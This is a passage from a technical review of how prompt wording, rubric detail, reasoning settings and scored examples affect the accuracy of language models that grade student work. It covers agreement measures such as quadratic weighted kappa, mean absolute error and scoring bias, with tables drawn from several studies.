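# How prompt wording, context length and scored examples change the accuracy of language models that score student work against a rubric

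## How a language model scores student work and how its agreement with human raters is measured

Automated scoring means using a computer program to mark student writing, aiming for marks close to those a trained person would give. Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, from 1966, predicted essay scores from surface features such as word count and sentence length, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.78, according to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Later systems replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks, but people still had to collect human-scored work and train a model on it. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) lets a teacher skip this step by pasting in a rubric and an essay and asking for a score.

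Agreement between language models and human raters varies widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. On the most common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, the reported values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Within one study, values ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across combinations of models, prompting strategies and datasets. Li and colleagues had also planned to record whether each study had engineered its prompt, but dropped this because so many papers left it unclear.

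The prompt is everything that goes to the language model for one scoring decision. (People who write tests also use "prompt" for the question the student answered. That question is the writing task, or the item.)

### One scoring call

For example, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) describes a reading question for which students read an 876-word story, name one trait of a character called Rose based on her conversations with two other characters, and support it with one detail from the story. Answers average 46 words. Scores range from 0 to 2. An acceptable trait earns one point and a supporting detail earns a second, but an answer without an acceptable trait earns nothing.

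To score one answer, a program assembles a single long text. The text opens with the instruction, which sets out the task, the score scale and the format of the reply. The instructions in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) begin "You are an expert essay grader" and then name the lowest and highest score. The context follows the instruction. It starts with the item and the rubric, may include the story the item is about, a model answer or a few scored examples (other students' answers with the scores that human raters gave them), and ends with the response to be scored.

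Tian and colleagues built a scorer of this kind for items from the Massachusetts state tests. Their program gives the model the same item, official rubric, sample responses at different score points and instructions each time, and changes only the student's work, so every student faces the same standard. Because it scores each student in a separate call, earlier work can't affect later scores, whereas a human rater who has just read ten weak essays may go easier on the eleventh.

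A language model returns text, so a program has to extract the score from it. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used models that can read page images to mark scanned undergraduate exam answers. They prompted the models to return a single line of JSON, a simple data format, containing a score and a short justification. A parser then extracted the score and capped it at the maximum for that criterion.

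This last step can go badly wrong. With no scored examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters, broke the requested format on 155 of 291 criteria, and the parser had to repair the output. Donut, a far smaller document-reading model, produced no usable marks until it was trained on the task. Unusable replies are left out of the agreement statistics, so a scorer that fails on the hard cases can look better than it is. It helps to report the share of calls that yielded a score.

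The model's temperature setting also matters because it controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. Kucia and colleagues set it to zero, as is usual when the aim is to give the same response the same score each time.

**Holistic and analytic scoring.** Holistic scoring gives a response one overall score, while analytic scoring gives it a separate score for each criterion, such as grammar or organisation. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues gathered, 37 used analytic rubrics, 26 used holistic ones and one used both. Tonmoy and colleagues point out that agreement on an answer's total can hide disagreement on its criteria. A model that scores the definition one mark too high and the example one mark too low still gets the total right.

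**Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning.** A zero-shot prompt contains no scored examples, and a few-shot prompt contains some. Neither changes the model, as fine-tuning does, so scored examples affect only the calls whose prompts include them.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on scored responses. Tonmoy and colleagues mostly used a less demanding form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. After training on 1,483 marks from the course examiners, Qwen2.5-VL's agreement with the examiner on new answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73. Fine-tuning requires those marks, as well as hardware and skill. Where plenty of scored work is available, the older approach of fine-tuning smaller models remains competitive. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) cites several studies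 from 2023 to 2025 in which such models tended to agree with human raters better than prompted language models did.

### Four datasets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from the same few public collections.

- **ASAP essays.** The Automated Student Assessment Prize was a 2012 competition on the data-science site Kaggle, as *S-GRADES* (2026) recounts, and its 12,978 essays, which *LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025) describes, come from students in grades 7 to 10 who answered eight different writing tasks.
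- **ASAP 2.0.** Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*, introduced about 25,000 argumentative essays by US secondary students, and added the source texts, demographic data and consistent rubrics that the first collection lacked; scores run from 1 to 6.
- **ASAP short answers.** This set has ten science and reading items, the question about Rose among them, with roughly 1,700 to 2,400 responses each.
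- **ELLIPSE.** Crossley, Tian and colleagues, in *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, published 6,482 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, each with one overall score and six analytic ones (cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions).

### Measuring agreement

Every measure below uses the model's score and the human reference score for each response. The reference score may come from one rater, the average of two raters' scores, or a discussion between raters who disagreed.

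Exact agreement is the share of responses where the two scores are identical. Adjacent agreement is the share where they differ by at most one point, so it can hide large differences in how often models match the human score exactly. On mathematics items, most of them scored from 0 to 4, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-5 had 83.9% exact agreement with the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4 had 53.9%, while their adjacent agreement was 99.3% and 97.0%.

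Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the model score and the human score, whatever its direction. Scoring bias is the average of the model score minus the human score, so a negative value means that the model is harsher than the raters. A model that scores half the responses one point too high and the other half one point too low has an MAE of 1 and a bias of 0.

Then there is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, the measure behind the range of 0.00 to 0.97 above. It corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance, and it penalises large gaps more than small ones:

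QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E), with w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i is the human score, j is the model score and N is the number of points on the scale. O is the number of responses that received scores i and j, and E is the number expected if the human and model scores were independent but each kept the same overall distribution. The sums run over every possible pair of scores.

Suppose 100 responses to a 0–2 item come out like this, with the expected counts in brackets:

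| | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 0** | 20 (7.5) | 10 (15) | 0 (7.5) | 30 |
| **Human 1** | 5 (10) | 30 (20) | 5 (10) | 40 |
| **Human 2** | 0 (7.5) | 10 (15) | 20 (7.5) | 30 |
| **Total** | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. Humans gave 30 responses a score of 0 and the model gave 50 responses a score of 1, so the count expected by chance in the cell for human 0 and model 1 is 30 × 50 / 100 = 15.

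Exact agreement is the sum of the diagonal, 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 out of 100, or 70%. QWK gives a match a weight of 0, a one-point gap a weight of 1/4 and a two-point gap a weight of 1. The 30 observed one-point gaps therefore give a weighted disagreement of 30 × 1/4 = 7.5. Chance would produce 50 one-point gaps and 15 two-point gaps, for a weighted disagreement of 50 × 1/4 + 15 × 1 = 27.5. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, or 1 − 7.5/27.5 = 0.73.

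If the model instead gave every response a 1, it would match the 40 responses that humans scored 1, so its exact agreement would be 40%. Its adjacent agreement would be 100%, because no score on a three-point scale is more than one point from the middle, and its bias would be 0. The observed disagreement would be 60 one-point gaps, each weighted 1/4, for a total of 15. The expected disagreement would also be 15, because pairing the model's scores with the human scores at random changes nothing when the model's scores are all the same. QWK = 1 − 15/15 = 0. Of these measures, only QWK shows that the model's scores carry no information about the responses, which is a good reason for its popularity.

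Hardy found that 65 of 75 studies that tested pretrained models on the ASAP short answers did not report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or did not cover all ten items. Some relied on plain accuracy, which is easy to inflate when most responses share a score.

Correlation, the other common substitute, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, which is a weaker property than agreement. A model that marked every response one point below the human score would have a perfect correlation and an exact agreement of zero.

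QWK has its own troubles. It depends on how the scores spread out, and *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns that it can come out misleadingly high or low when they pile up at one end. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found unstable or misleading values when they varied the size of the dataset, the balance of scores and the length of the scale. A fisheries question in Tonmoy and colleagues' exam data is a likely case. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL was off by only about 0.12 marks on average, yet its QWK was 0.27. Students had earned 92% of the available marks on that question, which probably left little variation for the model to track. (With 18 judgments in the test set, luck may have played a part too.)

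### Why the benchmark is two humans, and why it is shaky

An essay has no true score to look up, so the practical test of a model is whether it could replace a human rater without lowering agreement. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, reports that most researchers still judge automated scores by their agreement with human ones. The benchmark is the agreement between two people who score the same work independently. A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.73 means little unless we know the human benchmark for the same responses. Fixed cut-offs for acceptable agreement also exist, and they matter mainly when someone has to decide whether to use the scores.

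Agreement between human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), differs a lot between datasets. It is 0.745 for ASAP 2.0, according to *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025). Uto found values from 0.63 to 0.85 for the eight ASAP essay tasks, with an average of 0.754. The average for ELLIPSE's six analytic scores was only 0.501. A model with a QWK of 0.60 against the reference scores would be well below human agreement on ASAP 2.0 but above it on ELLIPSE.

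Human raters disagree partly because some are tired, careless or confused, and partly because they have different standards. Training does not remove all of this disagreement. The ELLIPSE project used 26 raters with experience of teaching English as a second language, who practised together until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.60 (the ordinary kappa, which treats every disagreement as equally bad). When they scored the 8,890 candidate essays on their own, kappa was between 0.52 and 0.60, depending on the criterion. A statistical analysis then sorted the raters into 13 levels of severity, so a student's score depended partly on who read the essay. The team removed 2,408 essays whose scores did not fit the statistical model well enough, so language models tested on ELLIPSE are not tested on the essays that raters scored most erratically.

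Uto starts by assuming that each rater's score is the response's true score plus a random error. Human-human agreement therefore compares two noisy scores. A language model is usually compared with the average of two raters' scores, in which some of the errors cancel out. Because this average is less noisy than a single rater's score, the model's agreement with it can exceed human-human agreement even if the model is no better than a good rater.

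The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the averaged score, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between responses. Even a perfect scorer's agreement with the averaged score cannot exceed the square root of that reliability. Uto simulated two raters who scored on a 0–10 scale with errors that had a standard deviation of 2 points. The raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.68, and a scorer that returned every true score reached only 0.89.

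For the ASAP essays, Uto estimates an average ceiling of 0.926. A model exactly as error-prone as one human rater would reach about 0.805, while human-human agreement is 0.754. A model at 0.78 would therefore exceed human-human agreement but still be somewhat noisier than a single rater. These estimates assume that raters err independently. If raters share a bias, such as one against a dialect or in favour of long essays, averaging their scores does not remove it, and the real ceiling may be lower.

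High agreement can also mean that a model has learned one person's marking habits. Tonmoy and colleagues asked two more faculty members to mark all 291 test criteria again. The markers gave the same mark on only 19.6% of criteria (marks could be fractions, which makes exact matches rarer), and the average QWK between pairs of humans was 0.551. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL reached a QWK of 0.727 with the original examiner. However, the model had trained on examiners' marks and the two faculty members had not, so the higher figure doesn't show that it marks better than a human. Tonmoy and colleagues attribute the result to calibration to the examiner.

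Hardy analyzed 890 results from published studies of the ASAP short answers and found no reliable relation between how well human raters agreed on an item and how well models scored it. High human agreement therefore shows only that the reference scores are trustworthy. The question about Rose is the extreme case. Human raters agreed at 0.968, the highest of the ten items, while GPT-4 reached only 0.495. When Hardy reran versions of the experiments, models often accepted answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a passing emotion or an action rather than a character trait. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one may well do better on this item.

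### When two prompt variants share a QWK

People who compare prompt variants often keep the one with the highest QWK. That can be a mistake, because QWK blends several things into one number. Uto gives an approximation that separates them:

QWK ≈ r × 2·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the correlation between model and human scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. The difference between the means is the scoring bias. A variant that ranks responses better than another can therefore score more harshly and still have the same overall agreement with human raters.

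For the 100 responses above, the first prompt variant had a QWK of 0.73 and a bias of 0. A hypothetical second variant scores all 30 of the human 0s correctly, but gives 20 of the 40 human 1s a 0 and 10 of the 30 human 2s a 1. Exact agreement is still 70% and MAE is still 0.30, but every error is now too low, so the bias is −0.30. QWK nevertheless rises to 0.77, because the correlation rises from 0.73 to 0.83 and the penalty for the lower mean is small. If a 0 means failing the item, the human raters failed 30 students, the first variant fails 25 and the second fails 50.

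Something similar happened in Tonmoy and colleagues' data. One of their scorers averaged the marks of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and brought in a third model, Pixtral, when their marks differed by more than one. Its QWK was nearly the same with zero-shot prompts (0.575) and few-shot prompts (0.570), but its bias went from +0.130 to −0.303 marks per criterion, a change of about 1.7 marks over an answer with four criteria.

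For this reason, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) reported bias as well as agreement coefficients in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, which compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 exam responses. Their best combination, Gemini 3.0 Pro with a detailed rubric, had an MAE of 0.10 and a bias of −0.014, so its errors were small and not consistently too high or too low.

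A bias near zero doesn't guarantee accurate scoring either, as the model that gave everybody a 1 demonstrates. Real models can tend towards similar behaviour. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) describes how a model may rank essays correctly from weakest to strongest and yet give most of them a 3 or a 4, where human raters use the whole range from 1 to 6. Strong essays then score too low and weak ones too high, while the average barely changes. Kucia and colleagues check for this by comparing the standard deviation of the model's scores with that of the human scores. If the model's is clearly smaller, its scores are bunched too closely around the middle.

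## Wording the instruction: role, strictness and requests for reasoning

A teacher who finds a model's marks too generous may well add a line to the prompt telling it to be strict. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) measured how such a line affects the marks on two practical programming exams from one university.

On the Computer Vision exam, 570 students answered three questions worth 35 points in total, plus a bonus question that the analysis leaves out. On the Machine Learning exam, 1,038 students answered three questions worth about 65 points. Two people independently marked every submission, and the average of their marks was the human reference score. Their totals differed by 2.61 points on average on the vision exam and by 5.13 on the machine learning exam. These differences are the human benchmarks for a model's MAE. As with QWK, averaging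 the two marks makes the benchmarks a little easy to beat.

Each call covered one question. The prompt held the question, its rubric, a reference solution, a breakdown of the points and the student's code, and it asked for a score and a rationale. The neutral version opened with "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The strict version replaced that line with three sentences and left the rest alone:

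- The role: "You are a HARSH teaching assistant."
- The minimum-score rule, which told the model to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for work that was unfinished, had bugs or strayed from the rubric.
- The ban on partial credit: "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

### What the strict preamble did to the vision exam

Habibullah and colleagues tested both versions on 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with 7 to 480 billion parameters, and on several closed ones. They considered a model unusable if its MAE reached 8 points, about three times the gap between the human graders. The strict preamble raised the MAE of 14 of the 17 open models to at least 8. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, gave almost every student zero on an exam where human graders gave an average of about 26 out of 35. GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56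 points.

| Model | MAE, neutral | MAE, strict |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview (closed) | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 4.69 | 6.90 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 9.66 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 | 9.82 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 26.04 |

The 8-point limit is a matter of judgement, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was within it by only 0.08 points. But the finding doesn't depend on the limit, because all 17 open models got worse and 11 ended up with an average error above 10 points.

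High accuracy under the neutral prompt did not guarantee accuracy under other wordings. GLM-4-32B was the best open model under the neutral prompt, nearly level with the human benchmark, so a department that tested only that prompt would have chosen a model that loses much of its accuracy when someone edits the first line. It is also unclear whether larger models handle changes in wording better. The two largest stayed in the usable range, but both are from the Qwen family, so it is hard to tell whether size or family helped them.

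The closed models became harsher but continued to grade. GPT-5.5's bias went from −1.65 to −4.25 points, and hardly any student got a total of zero. Its accuracy still fell, from slightly inside the human benchmark of 2.61 to well outside it.

### Tone or policy?

The preamble combines a harsh tone with two rules about credit, and either the tone or the rules might have made scoring less accurate. To separate their effects, Habibullah and colleagues kept the harsh role sentence and tested every combination of including or omitting each rule. They ran the resulting four prompts on the vision exam with three open models.

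| MAE on the vision exam | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| Harsh role only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| Harsh role + minimum-score rule | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| Harsh role + ban on partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| Harsh role + both rules | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

The harsh role raised each model's mean absolute error (MAE) by less than two points. The ban on partial credit was enough by itself to make Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B stop grading, while the minimum-score rule increased Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's error more than the ban did. In a companion test that kept both rules but described the model as a "FAIR" teaching assistant, Mistral-Small-24B still had an MAE of 25.05. Adding the word "harsh" to the neutral line without any rules raised MAE by less than 0.8 points on all five models tested.

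It isn't clear why one sentence has this effect. The cause may be a contradiction, since the preamble forbids partial credit while the rubric awards points task by task. Some models seem to ignore the rubric instead of applying both. If the contradiction were the only cause, removing the breakdown of points from the prompt should have improved the strict results, but it made them worse on all five models tested. That test isn't conclusive, because the rubric itself was still in the prompt.

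### Three ways of failing with a similar MAE

MAE shows how far off the marks are, but little about how they went wrong. Habibullah and colleagues counted how many students who were given zero by a model on question 1 still got marks on question 2. The results fell into three groups.

Five open models gave many students zero on question 1 and mostly zero on question 2 as well. Llama-3.1-8B did this to all 570 students. GLM-4.5-Air gave 361 students zero on question 1, and only 55 of them scored above zero on question 2.

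Five other models showed **selective zeroing**, giving a zero on one question and marking the next more or less normally. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on question 1, and 284 of them received marks on question 2. Scores from these five models sometimes contradicted the written rationales. One student received 12 out of 12 from both human graders but 0 from the model, even though its rationale listed completed tasks with points that added up to 10. The researchers read the rationales from two of these models and found partial credit in those for 20% of one model's zeros and 43% of the other's.

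The other seven open models and the two Gemini models marked nearly every student down, but did not give zeros on a large scale. Gemma-3-27B gave no student a zero on question 1, and its mean absolute error (MAE) was 11.55. GLM-4-32B gave 273 students a zero and had a lower MAE, 9.66.

Counting the zeros for each question reveals the first two patterns within minutes. Uniform severity is harder to spot because each mark looks plausible on its own, so detecting it requires a comparison with human scores.

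Habibullah and colleagues also tested two fixes for the strict prompt on four of the models whose accuracy it had reduced, using the first 100 students. Scoring each row of the rubric in its own call brought GLM-4-32B back into the usable range (MAE 5.01, against 2.24 with the neutral prompt), but not the other three. Llama-3.1-8B refused on every row, as it had on every question. The other fix graded the work with both the strict and neutral prompts, then used a third call to settle any differences. This brought all four models back to roughly their neutral-prompt accuracy, but it takes three calls, whereas deleting the two rules from the strict prompt takes only one.

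### Why the same preamble improved seven models on the other exam

On the machine learning exam, the strict preamble made ten open models less accurate and seven more accurate. MAE fell from 11.12 to 5.58 for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and from 10.64 to 5.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. On the vision exam, the same preamble had raised MAE for these two models, from 4.50 to 14.91 and from 3.14 to 9.82 respectively.

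The strict prompt affected the two exams differently because the models had been more generous on the machine learning exam under the neutral prompt, when 15 of the 17 gave marks that were too high. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B went from giving students an average of 10.44 points too many to 1.55 too few under the strict prompt. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave everyone zero, the correlation between a model's bias under the neutral prompt and the change in its MAE was −0.73, so the strict prompt tended to help more generous models more. On the vision exam, no model had over-marked by more than 1.68 points, so there was little generosity to correct, and none improved.

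Suppose that a model ranks students perfectly but gives marks that are too high, by a different amount on each of three exams, and that adding a preamble lowers every mark by 6 points.

| | Bias, neutral | Bias, strict | MAE, neutral | MAE, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam A | 0 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| Exam B | +3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exam C | +6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Measured by MAE, the preamble makes the scorer much less accurate on exam A and perfectly accurate on exam C. MAE doesn't change on exam B, so someone testing prompt sensitivity there might call the model robust, even though the preamble lowered every student's score by 6 points.

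GPT-5.5 comes close to this in the real data. The strict preamble lowered its average mark by 2.6 points on each exam. On the vision exam, its MAE rose by 2.00 because it had already been marking too low. On the machine learning exam, its bias went from +1.23 to −1.38 and its MAE rose by only 0.16. Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, is a more extreme case. Its average mark on the machine learning exam fell by nearly 14 points out of 65, while its MAE rose moderately, from 7.53 to 9.02.

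Lenient wording is no easier to control. A lenient preamble cut GPT-5.4's MAE on the vision exam from 4.69 to 2.69 but raised it on the machine learning exam from 4.30 to 8.30. A teacher who wants to use prompt wording to correct a model that scores too generously needs human scores from the same exam to know how much to lower the model's scores, and wording that works for one exam may not work for the next.

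### Roles and personas without a rule attached

Many scoring prompts open with a role, like the expert essay grader in Kucia and colleagues' instructions. There is little evidence that such a line makes scoring more accurate, and even a milder role can reduce accuracy. Habibullah and colleagues wrote two further preambles, "rigorous" and "exacting", which asked for precision in applying the rubric but left out the two rules. Of the 13 open models that received them, two left the usable range under each preamble. GLM-4-32B did slightly better with "rigorous" than with the neutral line (MAE of 2.74 against 2.85). GLM-4.5-Air's MAE doubled under "exacting", from 5.66 to 11.29.

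A scorer's persona probably matters more where the rubric leaves more to judgement. *Persona Matters* (2026) had three models score 4,500 simulated student answers under a range of personas. Kind and optimistic personas inflated the scores and malicious ones lowered them, and these shifts were 2.5 to 3 times as large on English tasks as on science tasks. The scores from gpt-oss-20b shifted about six times as much as those from the Qwen models. The experiment set the personas by adjusting the models' internal activations rather than describing the personas in the prompt, so it is indirect evidence about wording.

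Describing the student in the prompt may also affect the score. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade writing twice and changed one word, calling the student "White" in one prompt and "Black" in the other. The scores were 1 and 0 out of 2. Chance variation could produce that gap, and one pair of replies from the chat interface can't show how often such gaps occur. The result is still a good reason to leave a student's background out of the prompt, since the rubric doesn't depend on it.

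### Asking for reasons before the score

Asking a language model for written reasons can change the score it gives, because the model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and each depends on everything before it. The score therefore depends on the reasons only if the model writes them first, since reasons written afterwards can only justify a score already given.

An early experiment, *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 rated dialogues much higher when it gave its reasons before the score. The mean rating was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. Higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, though, and the experiment didn't test student work.

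*Applying large language models and chain-of-thought for automatic scoring* (Lee, Latif and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for student work. "Chain of thought" means reasoning that a model writes out step by step. The study used 1,650 middle-school responses to six science tasks about heat and the motion of particles. Half of the tasks had two score levels and the other half had three. GPT-4 scored every response with six prompts, and the table gives the average exact agreement with the human scores.

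| Prompt | No scored examples | Four scored examples |
|---|---|---|
| No request for reasoning, no item or rubric | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Reasoning, no item or rubric | 0.553 | 0.652 |
| Reasoning, with item and rubric | 0.683 | 0.698 |

The zero-shot prompts used the phrase "Let's think step by step" to request reasoning, while the few-shot prompts included human-written reasoning with the scored examples. Neither made much difference by itself. Accuracy improved when the prompts also included the item and the rubric, with a gain of about 13 percentage points for the zero-shot prompts.

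Lee and colleagues never tested a prompt with the rubric but without the reasoning, so the rubric may have produced the whole gain. Their study therefore can't establish that reasoning works when it comes with a rubric, although people often cite it as proof. The rubric probably contributed something, because the other prompts asked GPT-4 to score answers without showing it the question. The reasoning comparison was also weak, because GPT-4 gave reasons in the zero-shot condition without being asked.

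On one of the tasks, the improvement came from passing fewer weak answers. Without the rubric, GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, recognised 88% of the proficient answers but only 40% of the beginner ones. With the item and rubric, it still recognised 88% of the proficient answers, and the share of beginner answers it recognised rose to 82%.

*CoTAL* (Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 24.5% over a plain prompt with GPT-4. As in earlier work, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the method also uses scored examples and rounds of human refinement.

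*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) found that an essay scorer performed consistently better, and wrote better rationales, when it gave the score before the rationale. The scorer had been fine-tuned on rationales written by a larger model that was given the score. This training teaches a model to explain a known score, so I would not assume without a test that the result carries over to an ordinary prompted model.

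### Models that reason by default

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. The provider usually hides this text, and a setting controls how much of it the model produces. A request for reasoning therefore adds less than it did with GPT-4.

The first results for scoring were discouraging. *Are the Reasoning Models Good at Automated Essay Scoring?* (Yoshida, 2025) compared two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, with GPT-4o mini, which has no hidden reasoning, on English essays that experts had rated on a three-level scale. The reasoning models agreed significantly less with the experts. Scored examples helped the reasoning models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning had less impact.

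Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested newer models at several reasoning levels. The data were 900 conversations from the online learning provider Khan Academy, in which high-school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Each conversation had two or three yes-or-no criteria, and the human reference score was the majority vote of three trained raters. The table gives ordinary kappa, which is the same as QWK when there are only two possible scores.

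| Hidden reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | not available | 0.713 | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| Low | 0.794 | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Medium | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| High | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 |

More reasoning raised accuracy overall, and the trend was statistically significant, but the benefit varied by model. GPT-5.4's kappa rose by about 0.06 with a low level of reasoning. Going from low to high added only 0.003 and raised the cost of 1,000 calls from $3.95 to $6.12. Gemini 3 Flash needed the medium level to benefit. The two small GPT models did slightly worse at the low level than with no reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same at every level.

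Even the top row includes some reasoning, because Frohn's prompt always asked for a reason of up to 25 words before the verdict. The table therefore shows what hidden reasoning adds to a short written reason. Every condition included the written reason, so its own effect is unknown.

Temperature affected the accuracy of the small models. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 Nano had a kappa of 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Setting the temperature to zero to make scores repeatable can evidently reduce accuracy.

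In Habibullah and colleagues' exams, switching on hidden reasoning cut Gemini Flash-Lite's MAE from 3.34 to 2.05 on the vision exam and from 7.53 to 5.37 on the machine learning exam. It did not help the stronger gemini-3-flash-preview, whose MAE on the first 100 vision students was 1.23 without it and 1.39 with it. Model size does not simply predict the benefit, since in Frohn's data the smallest models were the ones that gained nothing.

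Reasoning also reduced the effect of the strict preamble. Flash-Lite's MAE under that preamble was 5.75 without hidden reasoning and 3.73 with it. The strict-preamble results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 come from runs with reasoning switched off, so these models may react less strongly with it on, which is how most people use them.

### Paraphrase and output format

The strict preamble changed the instruction's meaning. A rewording that keeps the meaning should affect a scorer less. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and swapped synonyms as noise that shouldn't affect a score, but treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

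Full rewordings can move scores a lot. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took prompts for judging machine-written text and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. People who compared the versions rated them as largely the same task. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, then judged the same material with every version. The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two sets of scores:

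- When a model received an identical prompt five times, kappa was 0.89.
- When human annotators worked from the different wordings, it was 0.80.
- When the models worked from the different wordings, it averaged 0.47 for judging whether an answer was correct and 0.28 for rating open-ended replies.

Judging correctness against a reference answer is the closest of these tasks to scoring a short answer, and the models' results on it ranged from 0.20 (Qwen3-VL) to 0.85 (GPT-oss-120B). Subasic and colleagues also grouped the wordings by features such as role framing, sentence form and how they specified the output. No feature consistently made the models agree more with one another, so there is no particular style of wording to recommend.

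It is unclear how far this carries over to student work, because most evidence on wording comes from the evaluation of machine-generated text (*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026). *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) ran a test closer to rubric scoring, giving GPT-4o-mini each rubric in its original form, with the criteria reversed, and reworded. QWK tended to shift more for methods that relied directly on the rubric text than for the paper's own method, which turns the rubric into a fixed specification before scoring and adjusts the spread of the scores afterwards.

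Habibullah and colleagues found that forcing their open models to produce valid JSON changed no scores but took 6.9 times as long. The rating scale may matter more. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) has a sound design for testing its effect, which is to change the scale and hold the rest of the prompt fixed.

Frohn's template puts the reason before the verdict, so the reason can influence the verdict. The reason can't influence the score if the template puts the score first, even if the instruction asks the model to think carefully before scoring.

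## How much of the rubric to give and whether to score criteria separately

A prompt can present a rubric as a list of criteria or as pages of text describing what earns each score. Kucia and colleagues compared the two on the same essays. Their short prompt gave only the scale and the names of the criteria. Their long prompt added the full descriptions, which for ELLIPSE meant a paragraph for each of five levels on each of six criteria.

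Five open models scored essays from three datasets without seeing any scored examples. ASAP 2.0 has one overall score per essay, ELLIPSE has six analytic scores, and DREsS has three (content, organisation and language). DREsS contains 8,487 essays and was built for research on English as a foreign language. The table shows QWK when the prompt only named the criteria, then when it described them in full.

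| Model | ASAP 2.0 | ELLIPSE | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 → 0.601 | 0.321 → 0.235 | 0.414 → 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 → 0.592 | 0.201 → 0.214 | 0.371 → 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 → 0.463 | 0.184 → 0.173 | 0.267 → 0.216 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 → 0.299 | 0.070 → 0.100 | 0.091 → 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 → 0.261 | 0.078 → 0.078 | 0.123 → 0.100 |

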